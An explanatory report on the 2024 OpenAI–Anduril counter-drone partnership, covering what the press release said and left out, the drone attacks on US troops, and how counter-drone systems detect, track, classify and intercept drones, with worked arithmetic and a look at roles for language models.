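# The OpenAI–Anduril partnership on counter-drone AI for the US military

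## What did OpenAI and Anduril announce in December 2024?

On 4 December 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Anduril Industries, an American maker of drones, weapons and military software, announced a partnership to defend US and allied forces against drone attacks. OpenAI would contribute its AI models, and Anduril its counter-drone equipment, a software platform called Lattice, and data about hostile drones and past efforts to stop them. ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* reproduces in full the six-paragraph press release from Anduril's website. Apart from a few remarks by spokespeople, the companies told the public nothing else that day.

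The US military already had reason to want help against drones. On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American service members at a base in Jordan and injured more than 40 others, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for lawmakers, *Department of Defense Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025). In September the Pentagon made counter-drone technology the focus of the second round of Replicator, its program for buying new equipment quickly. It published a new counter-drone strategy in December, the same month as the OpenAI announcement.

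### The two companies

OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to put safeguards ahead of speed. By late 2024, it had started turning itself into a more conventional for-profit firm, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*. Its main products are large language models, which are AI models that engineers train on very large amounts of text, and often images, until they can answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers so that its outputs come closer to what the examples call for.

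Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models, ruled out military work. The company moved fairly quickly after it dropped that wording. In October it said it was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cyber defenses for critical networks (AFP, *OpenAI to partner with military defense tech company*, 2024). In the same month, Lazzaro's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) described a wider sales effort. Fortune (2024) had already reported in August that Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir would bundle GPT-4 and other OpenAI models with Palantir's targeting and analysis tools for US military and intelligence customers. The Anduril deal appears to be the first that OpenAI itself struck with a weapons maker. The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with defense contractor Anduril for drone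 defense systems* called it OpenAI's first partnership in the defense sector, which is true only in that narrow sense.

Anduril was younger and smaller than OpenAI, and did only military work. It was co-founded in 2017 by Palmer Luckey, who had sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook for $2 billion. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said the company was founded on the idea that the next few decades of defense technology would mostly involve putting more cheap autonomous machines and more sensors on the battlefield. He said this in *How AI Is Changing Warfare*, an interview published by a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anduril. By December 2024 the company was selling drones, sensor towers that spot incoming drones, and command software. Its customers included the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. DroneXL (2024) gave its valuation as $14 billion.

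Counter-drone equipment was already a large part of Anduril's business. An undisclosed customer in the Defense Department had ordered 500 of the company's Roadrunner drone interceptors for $250 million (Albon, 2024, *Anduril, OpenAI join to boost counter-drone tech for US bases, troops*). Anduril also had a $200 million contract for the Marine Corps' vehicle-mounted air defenses (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance CUAS AI*). The partnership would therefore build on a working product line with paying customers, though it was not yet clear what OpenAI's models would contribute.

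### Counter-drone systems and Lattice

A counter-drone system is a set of sensors, software and weapons or jammers used together to detect and stop uncrewed aircraft. The official term is counter-unmanned aircraft system, which the press release shortens to CUAS. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* explains that each current method can either find a drone or defeat it, so a base generally needs at least one system for each job. Its sample defense for a single five-by-five-mile installation includes 36 separate systems.

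Command and control connects all of these. It consists of the people, procedures and software that a force uses to understand a situation and direct its response. In a counter-drone system, it covers everything between a radar detection and an order to jam or shoot.

Anduril's software for this, Lattice, combines data from many sensors into one picture and sends tasks to machines and weapons. A September 2024 Oracle press release about a deal between the two firms included Anduril's marketing description of Lattice, which says it "turns thousands of data streams into a real-time, 3D command and control center." In the same week as the OpenAI announcement, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anduril a three-year, $100 million contract to expand Lattice Mesh, the part of the platform that moves data between units, so that every service and regional command could use it.

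Anduril was also already calling Lattice an AI platform, and it listed computer vision (software that recognizes objects in images) and merging sensor data among its specialties. Lattice already had AI, and OpenAI's models would add a kind that works mainly through language.

### What the companies wrote

At the start of the release, OpenAI and Anduril said they would "develop and responsibly deploy" AI for "national security missions", a phrase that could cover nearly anything the armed forces or intelligence agencies do. The second paragraph narrows this to counter-drone systems and their ability to "detect, assess and respond to" dangerous aircraft "in real-time."

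Detecting means noticing that something is in the air, assessing means working out what it is and whether it is dangerous, and responding means doing something about it. "Real-time" means that all this happens while the drone is still on its way, though the companies gave no figure in seconds. They attributed all three tasks to the counter-drone system, which includes radars, jammers, interceptors and people, and did not write that an OpenAI model would do all three.

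For the models themselves they set out three smaller tasks:

- **To "rapidly synthesize time-sensitive data."** Presumably this means pulling reports from several sensors and databases into one short account before they go stale.
- **To "reduce the burden on human operators."** An operator during an attack may have several screens and many alerts to deal with, and software could sort or summarize some of them.
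- **To "improve situational awareness."** This is military language for knowing what is around you, where it is and what it is likely to do next.

The release gives no worked example of any of these, so the explanations of them are inferences. All three concern information rather than choosing a target or firing at it. In the release, Schimpf spoke of helping "military and intelligence operators to make faster, more accurate decisions", which fits that reading because it leaves the decisions with people. But the companies did not explicitly promise that a person would approve each shot, and their stated overall aim still included "respond".

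Anduril and OpenAI said they "will explore how leading edge AI models can be leveraged" for the three tasks. Taken literally, this commits them only to finding out whether the models are useful, and they could conclude that they aren't. Their wording elsewhere is firmer. In the opening line they wrote of deploying AI as well as developing it, and right after the sentence about exploring they wrote that the models "will help protect" military personnel. Readers therefore had some grounds for thinking that a product was on its way.

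According to the release, the models "will be trained on" Anduril's library of data about drone threats and counter-drone operations, which the company calls "industry-leading." The companies did not describe what the library holds. It might contain radar tracks, camera footage, radio recordings or written logs of engagements, which would suit a language model to very different degrees. The release also does not specify who would do the training. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) reported that OpenAI would use Anduril's data, while The Decoder reported that Anduril would do the training. "Trained" could mean that engineers would adjust a separate copy of a finished model on Anduril's records, which would produce a specialized military model. It could also mean adding the records to the training material for OpenAI's general models, which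 would put military data into a commercial model. People also use the word loosely for letting an unchanged model look things up in a database.

The companies said they would focus on counter-drone systems, but they described a wider threat. They wrote of "emerging unmanned systems and legacy manned platforms", the latter meaning older aircraft with pilots aboard, and Schimpf spoke of "urgent Air Defense capability gaps across the world." The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* (2024), which drew on internal messages that the Washington Post had seen, reports that some OpenAI employees asked that same Wednesday how the company would keep its technology from being used against crewed aircraft.

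In the third paragraph, the companies called the "accelerating race" between the United States and China to lead in AI a "pivotal moment", and warned that the United States could lose a technological edge that had supported its security for decades. Anduril was blunter in a post about the deal on X, writing that "America needs to win" (The Washington Times, 2024). This argument supports AI companies working with the Pentagon in general, and would apply equally to a logistics tool or a translation service. It has little to do with the drone attacks that US forces were facing. Defense officials blamed the Jordan strike on militias backed by Iran, and the Houthis attacked shipping in the Red Sea with drones similar to Iranian models. The same paragraph gives the partnership a second purpose that goes well beyond air defense, which is to ensure that the Defense Department and the intelligence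 agencies have access to the most advanced AI.

The companies end the release by promising that the work will be "subject to robust oversight" and "guided by technically-informed protocols emphasizing trust and accountability." They did not publish the protocols with the release or say who had written them, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone was following them.

### What they left out

A press release is not a contract, and some silence is normal, particularly in military work. Still, the list of missing terms is long:

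- **Price.** Albon noted that the companies did not disclose whether there was any funding at all, which is a larger gap than an undisclosed sum.
- **Duration.** There is no start date, end date or term.
- **Which models.** GPT-4o and o1, two of OpenAI's leading models at the time, appear in the first sentence, but only as examples of what OpenAI makes. Quartz took them to be candidates for the counter-drone work, which is a reasonable guess that the text doesn't confirm.
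- **Where the models would run.** A model in a distant data center depends on a communications link, while one on hardware in the field (edge deployment) has to fit on much smaller computers.
- **A military customer.** No service, command or base had agreed to use the result, as far as the release goes.
- **Tests and delivery.** The companies set no date for a trial and no measure of success.
- **The overseer.** "Robust oversight" could mean OpenAI's staff, Anduril's, the Pentagon's or some outside body.

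Secrecy can't explain all of these. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Defense Department's other official name since September 2025), OpenAI publicly stated that under its 2026 Pentagon contract, its models would run only in the cloud and not at the edge, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved. Nothing as specific accompanied the Anduril deal.

### What spokespeople added, and how reporters read it

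OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the technology developed with Anduril would have only defensive applications, according to The Independent's *OpenAI announces weapons company partnership to provide AI tech to military*. This is the limit people most often attach to the partnership, but it does not appear in the release. OpenAI's leaders told worried employees much the same. The statement is a public commitment by OpenAI alone, and it doesn't define "defensive" or explain how OpenAI would enforce the limit against a partner that also makes drones capable of lethal attack.

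In Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?*, an Anduril spokesperson explained that OpenAI's language model would help turn the large amount of data from Lattice and its sensors into something operators and analysts could use. The spokesperson said that adding OpenAI's tools to the Lattice network would help "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately" and give operators the information they needed while keeping them out of danger. This is the clearest description from that day of how the companies intended to use the model. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Defense One's questions.

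Reporters differed on what would happen to the models. Some wrote that the models would be integrated into Anduril's systems, some that they would be trained on Anduril's data, and some reported both.

| Report | Models combined with Anduril's systems | Models trained on Anduril's data |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Yes | Yes |
| Bloomberg Law | Yes | Yes, by OpenAI |
| Defense One | Yes, added to Lattice | Not mentioned |
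| AFP | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Stone and Jain (Reuters) | Not mentioned | Yes |
| The Washington Times | Not mentioned | Yes |

The reports differ mostly because reporters picked different sentences from the release. It describes "bringing together" the models with Lattice and, a paragraph later, training them. Only Defense One had new evidence, from Anduril's spokesperson, and it supports integration. The only evidence for training is the one sentence in the release. The two are compatible. Anduril can connect an existing model to Lattice without retraining it, much as other businesses connect OpenAI's models to their own software. Training a model on years of drone encounters takes more work and requires Anduril to let its data be used.

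Reporters also differed in how settled they made the plan sound. Albon and The Washington Times quoted the word "explore", and Quartz wrote that the companies would "look into" uses. Bloomberg wrote in its opening sentence that OpenAI was partnering with Anduril "to incorporate" its technology into anti-drone systems, without indicating that this was still undecided. Axios described counter-drone work as the "initial focus", which suggests that more would follow. The release doesn't use the word "initial", but its opening reference to "national security missions" is broad enough to include other work.

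Defense One suggested that the deal might be connected to Anduril's new $100 million Pentagon contract, which it described as paying for "edge data integration", the rapid gathering and sorting of battlefield data. If so, the partnership would have had a budget and a military user from the start. The timing and subject fit, but neither company said the two were connected, and the release does not mention the contract.

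## How does a counter-drone system find and stop a drone?

In their press release, OpenAI and Anduril summarized the work of a counter-drone system as detect, assess and respond. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, breaks it into more steps. The defenders have to notice the drone, locate and track it, identify it, pick a weapon, use it, check whether it worked and decide whether to try again. Military writers call this sequence a kill chain, and the defenders usually have a few minutes to complete it.

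### Why small drones are hard to stop

Air defenses can shoot down jets and missiles, and engineers designed many of them to find large, fast, high-flying aircraft. Most small drones are much slower than jets and missiles. The drones that CBO, Congress's budget agency, studied are less than 10 feet long, weigh under 600 pounds, and differ from jets in nearly every characteristic that affects radar detection.

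The most obvious difference is size. A radar sends out radio waves and measures what bounces back. The waves spread out on the way to the target and again on the way home, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. A radar's range therefore grows only with the fourth root of how strongly the target reflects:

range ∝ (reflectivity)^(1/4)

If a drone reflects one ten-thousandth as much as an airliner, the radar loses it at a tenth of the distance.

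Flying low shortens the range too, because a radar needs a clear line to its target. Over flat ground, the farthest it can reach is roughly

distance in km ≈ 4.1 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in meters.

The horizon limits the range of a radar on a 10-meter mast to about 420 km against a jet at 10,000 meters and about 42 km against a drone at 50 meters. Hills, trees and buildings make the range against the drone much shorter still.

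A slow drone gives the defender more time but can be harder to detect. Many radars distinguish aircraft from the ground by the change in frequency that movement causes, and they filter out anything moving below a certain speed, which can include a slow drone. If operators lower that cut-off, the radar also shows many birds and swaying trees, which CBO lists among the things that resemble small drones. Some drones can also hover, move quickly to a new spot and hover again.

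Finally, drones are cheap enough to send in large numbers. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in the 2026 Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that Iran gave up on fighting the US military conventionally and used thousands of low-cost drones instead. As far as he could tell, the drones had no AI. Another panelist, the former CIA official Amy McAuliffe, said that most followed preprogrammed routes, and that in the first weeks Iran fired them in large barrages together with ballistic and cruise missiles.

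### The attacks on US forces

Drone attacks injured American troops in the Middle East months before one killed anyone. On 17 October 2023, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell, Iranian-backed militias sent two drones at al-Asad Airbase in Iraq. US forces shot one down, but the other got through damaged and injured several people. The next day at al-Tanf, a US base in Syria, the defenders stopped one drone and missed another, which caused minor injuries.

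The attack that killed three soldiers in Jordan on 28 January 2024 hit a small base called Tower 22. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that the Army's investigation put the wounded at more than 70, compared with more than 40 in the congressional briefing. About 90 minutes before the strike, the base received a warning that local militias had posted on Telegram about plans for a drone attack. At 5:30 a.m. the night crew was watching an American drone come in to land. A minute later, an unknown object appeared on the radar display, approaching from the south. Nobody assessed it as a threat or ordered people to take cover, and about four minutes later the drone hit the living quarters.

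Crew members told investigators that they had seen two objects but took them for birds or thought they were too far away to matter. They were tired from 12-hour night shifts, and their radars could not classify the objects they detected. The base had only electronic defenses because Army Central, the command responsible for the region, had turned down requests for a system that could shoot drones down. The command had also turned down requests for a better radar. A week after the attack, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford reported in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* that an early military assessment suggested the drone had flown too low to be detected. The full investigation, which is better evidence, points mainly to a radar detection that nobody followed up.

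A deadlier attack came during the war with Iran, which began with US and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026. On 1 March a drone killed six Army Reserve soldiers at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first described the weapon as a projectile that had got past air defenses, and the Pentagon confirmed a day later that it was a drone, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. More than 20 others were wounded, according to IBTimes UK's *Six US Service Members Killed in Kuwait After Hegseth Allegedly Overrode Warnings*, which also reports that lawmakers and survivors called the deaths preventable.

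The Army disagrees. Its investigators concluded that "every effort" had gone into preventing casualties and that US radar did not detect the drone, according to Times Republican's *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026) identifies the drone as a jet-powered model from Iran's Shahed series of one-way attack drones, which crash into their targets and explode. The Army's report is nearly 400 pages long, but CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes it as heavily redacted, which limits how far outsiders can check the conclusion.

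The number of later deaths caused by drones is less clear. Two soldiers died and a third went missing on 17 July at a base in Jordan while US and partner forces were defending against both ballistic missiles and drones (Gambrell and Ezzidin, 2026, *Two U.S. troops are dead and another is missing after Iran attacks*). The military did not attribute the deaths to either weapon in its statement. The Pentagon later identified a sergeant it believed to be the third soldier killed (Barrett, 2026, *Pentagon identifies third American soldier killed in Iranian attack in Jordan*). In the same few days, another service member died after an Iranian drone attack in Iraq (RFE/RL, *US Military Death Toll Rises With Fatality In Iraq*).

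By 19 October 2026, the Pentagon's casualty database listed 21 dead and 865 injured in the war and in continuing operations in the region (Richardson, 2026, *Latest Pentagon casualty report for Middle East operations against Iran*). These figures cover all causes, including missiles and accidents. Totals vary between reports, partly because the Pentagon moved four deaths into a separate category in July (CBS News, *Pentagon lists 4 killed in Iran war under "Overseas Operations Casualties"*). Drones killed nine Americans at Tower 22 and Port Shuaiba and probably killed the one in Iraq. Their share of the other deaths is unclear.

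### Detection

No sensor works against every drone, so a well-equipped base uses several types. CBO's estimates of their range against small drones are below, with the warning time each would give if a drone flew straight at the sensor at 40 meters per second (about 90 mph), a speed assumed for illustration.

| Sensor | Range in CBO's estimate | Warning at 40 m/s | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
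| Radar | About 6 miles (9.7 km) | 240 seconds | Drones behind hills or buildings, or lost among birds and ground echoes |
| Radio-frequency sensor | About 2.5 miles (4 km) | 100 seconds | Drones that send and receive no radio signals |
| Visible-light camera | About 2 miles (3.2 km) | 80 seconds | Drones in darkness, fog, rain or smoke |
| Thermal infrared camera | About 1.3 miles (2.1 km) | 50 seconds | Drones close to the temperature of their background |

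Most systems start with radar because it has the longest range and can track many objects at once. However, an enemy can detect its radio waves and use them to locate it. CBO reports that radars for small drones usually work at lower frequencies than those built to track rockets and shells. But LIDS, the Army's main counter-drone system for fixed sites, uses a radar in the higher band, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS).

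Radio-frequency sensors pick up the link between a drone and its pilot, and good ones can locate both. The sensors transmit nothing, so they are hard for an enemy to find. Software compares the signal with a library of known drones, which somebody has to keep up to date. The sensors' serious weakness is that a drone can fly without a radio link. It can follow a preprogrammed route, and in Ukraine both sides also steer drones through thin fiber-optic cables that trail behind them. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that these sensors are ineffective against Shaheds, the type of drone that killed the soldiers in Kuwait.

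Cameras are better for checking something another sensor has found than for searching the sky, because a zoomed-in camera covers only a narrow patch at a time. At Tower 22, the base's powerful surveillance camera was following the American drone when the attacking drone arrived. Infrared cameras come in two main types. Short-wave cameras need some outside light, though moonlight can be enough, while thermal cameras detect the drone's own heat. Small electric motors give off little heat, which partly explains why thermal cameras detect small drones only at short range.

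Microphones are a cheap supplement to other sensors. Ukraine has attached large numbers of them to cell phone towers to pick up the distinctive engine noise of Shahed drones and direct mobile gun teams. They work less well near traffic or fighting, and their range is short. People at Tower 22 heard a whirring like a lawn mower only at about the moment of the explosion.

Anduril sells towers that carry both radar and cameras, so that one can check what the other detects. It has also bought sensor makers, including Numerica's radar business in December 2024 and American Infrared Solutions in October 2025.

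### Tracking and fusion

A single radar echo shows where something was at one instant. To aim a weapon or even a camera, the system needs a track, a running estimate of where the object is, how it is moving and what it is. Software builds the track by repeatedly predicting where the object should be and correcting that prediction when a new measurement arrives. The textbook method is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Working systems, presumably including Lattice, use more elaborate related methods.

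In the simplest version, the filter keeps two numbers for a drone flying straight toward the radar. One is its estimated distance, x. The other is the uncertainty of that estimate, P, which is the square of the typical error. If the drone is closing at speed v and the radar reports every t seconds, the prediction step is:

predicted x = x − v × t

predicted P = P + Q

Q is extra uncertainty to allow for whatever the drone may have done since the last report, such as turning or slowing down. Then the radar reports a measured distance, z, whose own uncertainty is R. The correction step is:

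K = predicted P / (predicted P + R)

new x = predicted x + K × (z − predicted x)

new P = (1 − K) × predicted P

K is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how far the new estimate moves from the prediction toward the radar measurement. It is close to 1 when the prediction is uncertain and the radar is precise, and small when the radar is noisier than the prediction.

Suppose the filter estimates that a drone is 4,000 meters away and closing at 40 m/s, with P at 300 and Q at 100. One second later it predicts 3,960 meters with an uncertainty of 400, a typical error of 20 meters. The radar measures 3,950 meters with a typical error of 10 meters, so R is 100. K is then 400 / 500, or 0.8, and the new estimate is 3,960 − 0.8 × 10 = 3,952 meters. The new uncertainty is 0.2 × 400 = 80, a typical error of about 9 meters, which is smaller than that of either the prediction or the radar measurement. A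 full version does the same for position and speed in three dimensions, using matrices instead of single numbers.

Small drones make Q hard to choose. A mortar shell follows a predictable arc, so engineers can set Q low and get a smooth, precise track within a few readings. A drone can stop or turn without warning, so they have to set Q high, which lets the track follow sharp turns but also makes it follow more of the radar's random errors.

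Sensor fusion extends the method to several sensors. Suppose a second, less accurate radar measures the same drone at 3,965 meters, with an R of 320. The software runs the correction step again, starting from 3,952 meters and an uncertainty of 80. K is now 80 / 400, or 0.2, and the estimate moves to about 3,955 meters with a typical error of 8 meters. Even a less accurate sensor improves the estimate a little, but combining different kinds of information helps more. A radar supplies the distance, a radio sensor may identify the drone's model, and a camera may show whether the drone is carrying a bomb.

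Fusion can also go wrong when the software matches a reading to the wrong track, a mistake that is hard to avoid when two drones cross or a bird flies past one. If the clocks on two sensors differ by half a second, a drone flying at 40 m/s appears in two places 20 meters apart, and the operator may see two drones instead of one. This arithmetic doesn't involve language, and an ordinary processor can do it many times a second.

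### Classification and false alarms

Once the system is tracking an object, an operator or software has to identify it. The system can compare the object's speed, height and path with those of known drones, check any radio signal against a library and run image-recognition software on the camera feed. If the object is a drone, the operator or software also has to determine whether it is friendly, which the model alone may not show. In Ukraine, both sides fly the same commercial models. Pettyjohn and Campbell single out identification as a step that AI could speed up, and some advanced systems already use computer vision to compare data from several sensors.

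An accurate classifier can still produce mostly false alarms if real threats are rare. Take an illustrative case in which 1 track in 1,000 is hostile. The classifier catches 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2% of the others. For 100,000 tracks, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not hostile | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

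Of the 2,097 alarms, 99 (about 4.7%) would be real, so operators would face about 20 false alarms for every real one. They could easily learn to assume that the next alarm is another bird.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose every alarm goes to a camera that is as accurate as the first classifier and makes its mistakes independently. The camera would confirm about 98 of the 99 hostile tracks and only about 40 of the 1,998 false ones, so about 71% of the confirmed alarms would be real. However, the system would miss one more drone, and the check would add seconds to each response. Assuming independent mistakes is also probably optimistic, since both the classifier and the camera might mistake a large bird gliding in a straight line for a drone.

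The share of alarms that are real also depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. If 1 track in 10 is hostile, as might happen during a raid, about 85% of the original classifier's alarms are real, with no change to the software. This is why a warning like the one that reached Tower 22 is valuable. It should have made the crew readier to treat an ambiguous object as a drone, at least for long enough to point the camera at it. The second-in-command did tell them to stay vigilant, but investigators found that the base's training and drills were inadequate, so the crew may not have known what to do differently.

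### The decision and the clock

Someone then has to decide what to do. At Tower 22, this step failed even though the equipment had picked something up. An enlisted soldier, not an officer, was in charge of the night shift. Investigators found confusion about roles and said the crew did not feel able to make important decisions. Policy, as well as engineering, determines who may approve a shot and when a system may fire without approval.

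A crew has little time to stop a drone. If sensors first detect one 4 km away and it approaches at 40 m/s, it will arrive in 4,000 / 40 = 100 seconds. The breakdown of those 100 seconds below is invented for illustration, and a real crew might be faster or slower at any step.

| Step | Seconds | Drone's distance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the detection and build a track | 10 | 3,600 m |
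| Point a camera and classify the object | 20 | 2,800 m |
| Decide whether to engage | 25 | 1,800 m |
| Choose and launch an interceptor | 10 | 1,400 m |
| Interceptor flies to the drone | 15 | 800 m |
| Check whether it worked | 5 | 600 m |
| Left over for a second attempt | 15 | 0 m |

The second attempt is barely possible. If launching again takes another 10 seconds, the drone will be 200 meters away when the second interceptor leaves, and the two will meet a little over 100 meters from the launcher. At that distance, debris or the drone's explosives could still land on the base.

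The schedule also leaves little time to spare. If the sensors detect the drone at 2 km, it arrives in 50 seconds, while the crew is still deciding. Doubling the drone's speed has the same effect, which is one reason jet-powered Shaheds are worrying. Detection at CBO's radar range of about 6 miles gives the crew about four minutes, close to the time that passed at Tower 22. That was probably enough to do something useful, even at a base with nothing that could shoot a drone down.

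Sounding the alarm might have been the most useful response. People can take cover while the crew is still identifying the object. Ordering them to do so requires less certainty than firing, because a false alarm interrupts sleep, while a mistaken shot could destroy a friendly aircraft. But too many false alarms could lead soldiers to stop responding.

### Effectors

The part of the system that stops the drone is called an effector. The choice of effector depends on how the drone navigates and how far away it is.

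Jammers drown out the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Many commercial drones then return home, hover or land. CBO puts the range of a fixed jammer at 1 to 2 miles and of a handheld one at about 550 yards. A drone flying at 40 m/s covers 550 yards in under 13 seconds. In 2019, a vehicle-mounted Marine Corps jammer reportedly brought down an Iranian drone in the Persian Gulf. Jamming the radio link doesn't stop drones that fly without one. Defenders can instead jam such a drone's satellite navigation to push it off course, or feed it a false position (spoofing). Drones with a backup way to navigate may still reach the target.

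Guns are plentiful and fire cheap ammunition, but they have a short range, and rounds that miss can cause damage where they land. Rockets reach farther. Missiles have the longest range and the best guidance, though heat-seeking ones are less effective against small electric drones. Fighter jets and warships can attack drones that are still hundreds of miles from their targets.

Interceptor drones fall between a missile and an ordinary drone. The Army's Coyote, a one-way interceptor made by Raytheon, can circle and attack again if it misses. According to CRS, Army officials had credited it with 170 successful interceptions by 2024. Interceptors of this kind have to be faster than their targets, and any that wait in the air also need endurance.

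Two newer kinds of weapon use energy instead of ammunition. A high-energy laser burns through the drone, but CBO estimates that the beam has to stay on it for tens of seconds, and dust and humidity weaken the beam. High-power microwaves damage a drone's electronics and can hit many drones at once, but their range is only a few kilometers and they can damage friendly electronics too.

All of these methods can fail, so bases also need nets, blast walls and bunkers. The right mix varies by site. A barracks and a runway may need quite different protection, according to Adam Scher, a spokesman for JIATF-401, the Army-led task force that has coordinated US counter-drone work since 2025 (Vincent (2026), in *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input*).

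### How Lattice links the steps

Anduril sells equipment for most of these steps. Its towers detect and track drones, and its Pulsar jammers disrupt the drones' radio links. Anvil is a small four-rotor drone that rams other drones and can reportedly fly at up to 200 mph. After launch, it finds its target with computer vision and strikes when an operator gives the command. A version called Anvil-M carries explosives. Roadrunner is a larger, jet-powered interceptor that takes off vertically and can return and land if the operators decide not to use it.

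Lattice connects the sensors to the interceptors and jammers. Judging from Anduril's public descriptions, the process typically starts when a tower's radar detects an object and Lattice opens a track. Lattice then turns a camera toward the object's predicted position, adds what the camera finds to the same track and labels the object. The operator sees one symbol on a map with the supporting evidence attached, and does not have to compare separate screens. If the operator approves an engagement, Lattice assigns the track to an interceptor or jammer and keeps updating the track as the drone moves.

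Other systems do this too. The Army's LIDS combines several companies' equipment (radars, cameras, jammers and Coyotes), and a separate Army program called FAADC2 links it all. CBO included a command-and-control system in every layered defense it priced, partly because software can help a commander assign weapons to incoming drones. Anduril markets Lattice as able to connect other companies' equipment as well as Anduril's own.

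A link like this could plausibly have helped at Tower 22. If a radar alert had automatically turned the camera, the crew would have had a picture of the unknown object while there was still time to act, provided the camera could find it in the dark. The software alone seems less likely to have helped at Port Shuaiba. If neither the radar nor any other sensor detected the drone, Lattice would have had no data to work with.

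### Cost and saturation

Defenders often spend far more to stop a drone than the attacker spent to send it. In the Middle East, the US military used up billions of dollars of munitions on cheap drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense*. The available prices are rough, and they measure different things:

| Item | Approximate price | Where the figure comes from |
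|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone | Under $250,000, often far less | CBO's upper limit for the drones it studied |
| Rocket | Under $20,000 | Pettyjohn and Campbell |
| Short-range missile | $450,000 to $1 million | Pettyjohn and Campbell |
| Interceptor drone | Usually between a rocket and a missile | Pettyjohn and Campbell |
| Fixed jammer with its detector | About $1.1 million installed, then very little per use | Calculated from CBO's $1.3 billion for 100 sites with 12 units each |

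Anduril's Roadrunner seems expensive for an interceptor drone. The $250 million contract for 500 of them averages $500,000 each, although the money may also have covered other equipment and support. The Army has a similar problem with the Coyote, which its officials have described as effective but not necessarily cost-effective against cheap drones.

If a Shahed-type drone costs $35,000 (a round number for illustration, since Iran doesn't publish a price), a $450,000 missile costs about 13 times as much as its target, and a $1 million missile about 29 times as much. A $20,000 rocket costs less than the drone. But weapons sometimes miss, so a fairer figure is the price of a shot divided by its chance of hitting. If half the rockets hit, destroying each drone costs an average of $40,000 in rockets, slightly more than the price of the drone.

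This comparison leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. Firing a $1 million missile to save a warship or a barracks full of people is an easy decision, but the expense adds up when there are many drones. At the assumed price, 100 drones cost the attacker $3.5 million, while stopping them with one missile each costs the defender between $45 million and $100 million. The defender may also run out of missiles long before it runs out of money. Even the cheaper weapons can be scarce. In June 2025, the United States diverted rockets intended for Ukraine to its own forces in the Middle East for use against drones.

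When many drones arrive together, the number a weapon can stop in the time available may matter more than its price. Suppose 20 drones approach at 40 m/s. A laser with a range of 2 km has 50 seconds to fire at them, so if it needs 20 seconds for each, it destroys two. A launcher with eight interceptors can stop at most eight before reloading. A radio jammer could disrupt a whole group of piloted drones, but none of these 20 if they are preprogrammed. Pettyjohn and Campbell think high-power microwaves are the best answer to swarms of smaller drones, but only as a last line of defense, since there is no time for another attempt if the microwaves fail.

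The best effector for a single drone may be a poor choice for the first drone of 20. Against one drone, the crew can use whatever is most likely to work. Against a large group, it makes sense to jam the drones that depend on radio or satellite signals, use guns and rockets on those that come close enough, and save missiles for targets that nothing else can stop. Iran's barrages made saving missiles especially important, because a missile fired at a drone can't be used against the ballistic or cruise missile behind it. CBO warns that a big enough attack could overwhelm even the most complete defense it priced, at $74 million for one base.

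## What could a language model add to drone defense?

Much of the work in a counter-drone system is arithmetic on sensor readings, which ordinary software already does quickly and well. Language models are better suited to summarizing many reports, answering questions and making vague instructions precise. A language model would therefore most plausibly sit between Lattice and the operator rather than inside the tracking software.

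OpenAI and Anduril promised to synthesize data faster, reduce operators' work and improve situational awareness, but did not publish a design. Five specific jobs would fit those promises. The details in the table are inferred from how similar tools work.

| Job | What the model receives | What it produces | Who or what uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize | Tracks, alerts and written reports, all as text | A few sentences | The operator |
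| Answer questions | A question in plain English and access to a database | An answer or a table | The operator or an analyst |
| Rank threats | Each drone's position, speed, label and likely target | An ordered list with reasons | The operator, who can reorder it |
| Translate orders | A spoken or typed order | Structured commands | Lattice, which checks them and tasks the machines |
| Review past engagements | Logs and messages from earlier incidents | Timelines and recurring patterns | Analysts and trainers |

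### Summaries, questions and reviews

Suppose Lattice is following 40 objects around a base. Software would turn each track into a line of text with its position, speed, heading and label. The model would receive those lines along with the shift log, the schedule of friendly flights and any intelligence warnings. It might write that track 17 is unidentified, 6 km to the south and approaching, that no friendly flight is due from that direction, and that a recent warning mentioned drones.

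The best case for a language model in drone defense is probably that it could connect a radar track to a warning written in prose, perhaps in Arabic. A simple rule could flag track 17 for being unidentified and getting closer, but it would struggle to make that connection. The crew at Tower 22 had a warning based on Telegram posts and an unexplained object on the radar, and did not act on the two together. A summary would have put them side by side, although a tired crew could have missed that too.

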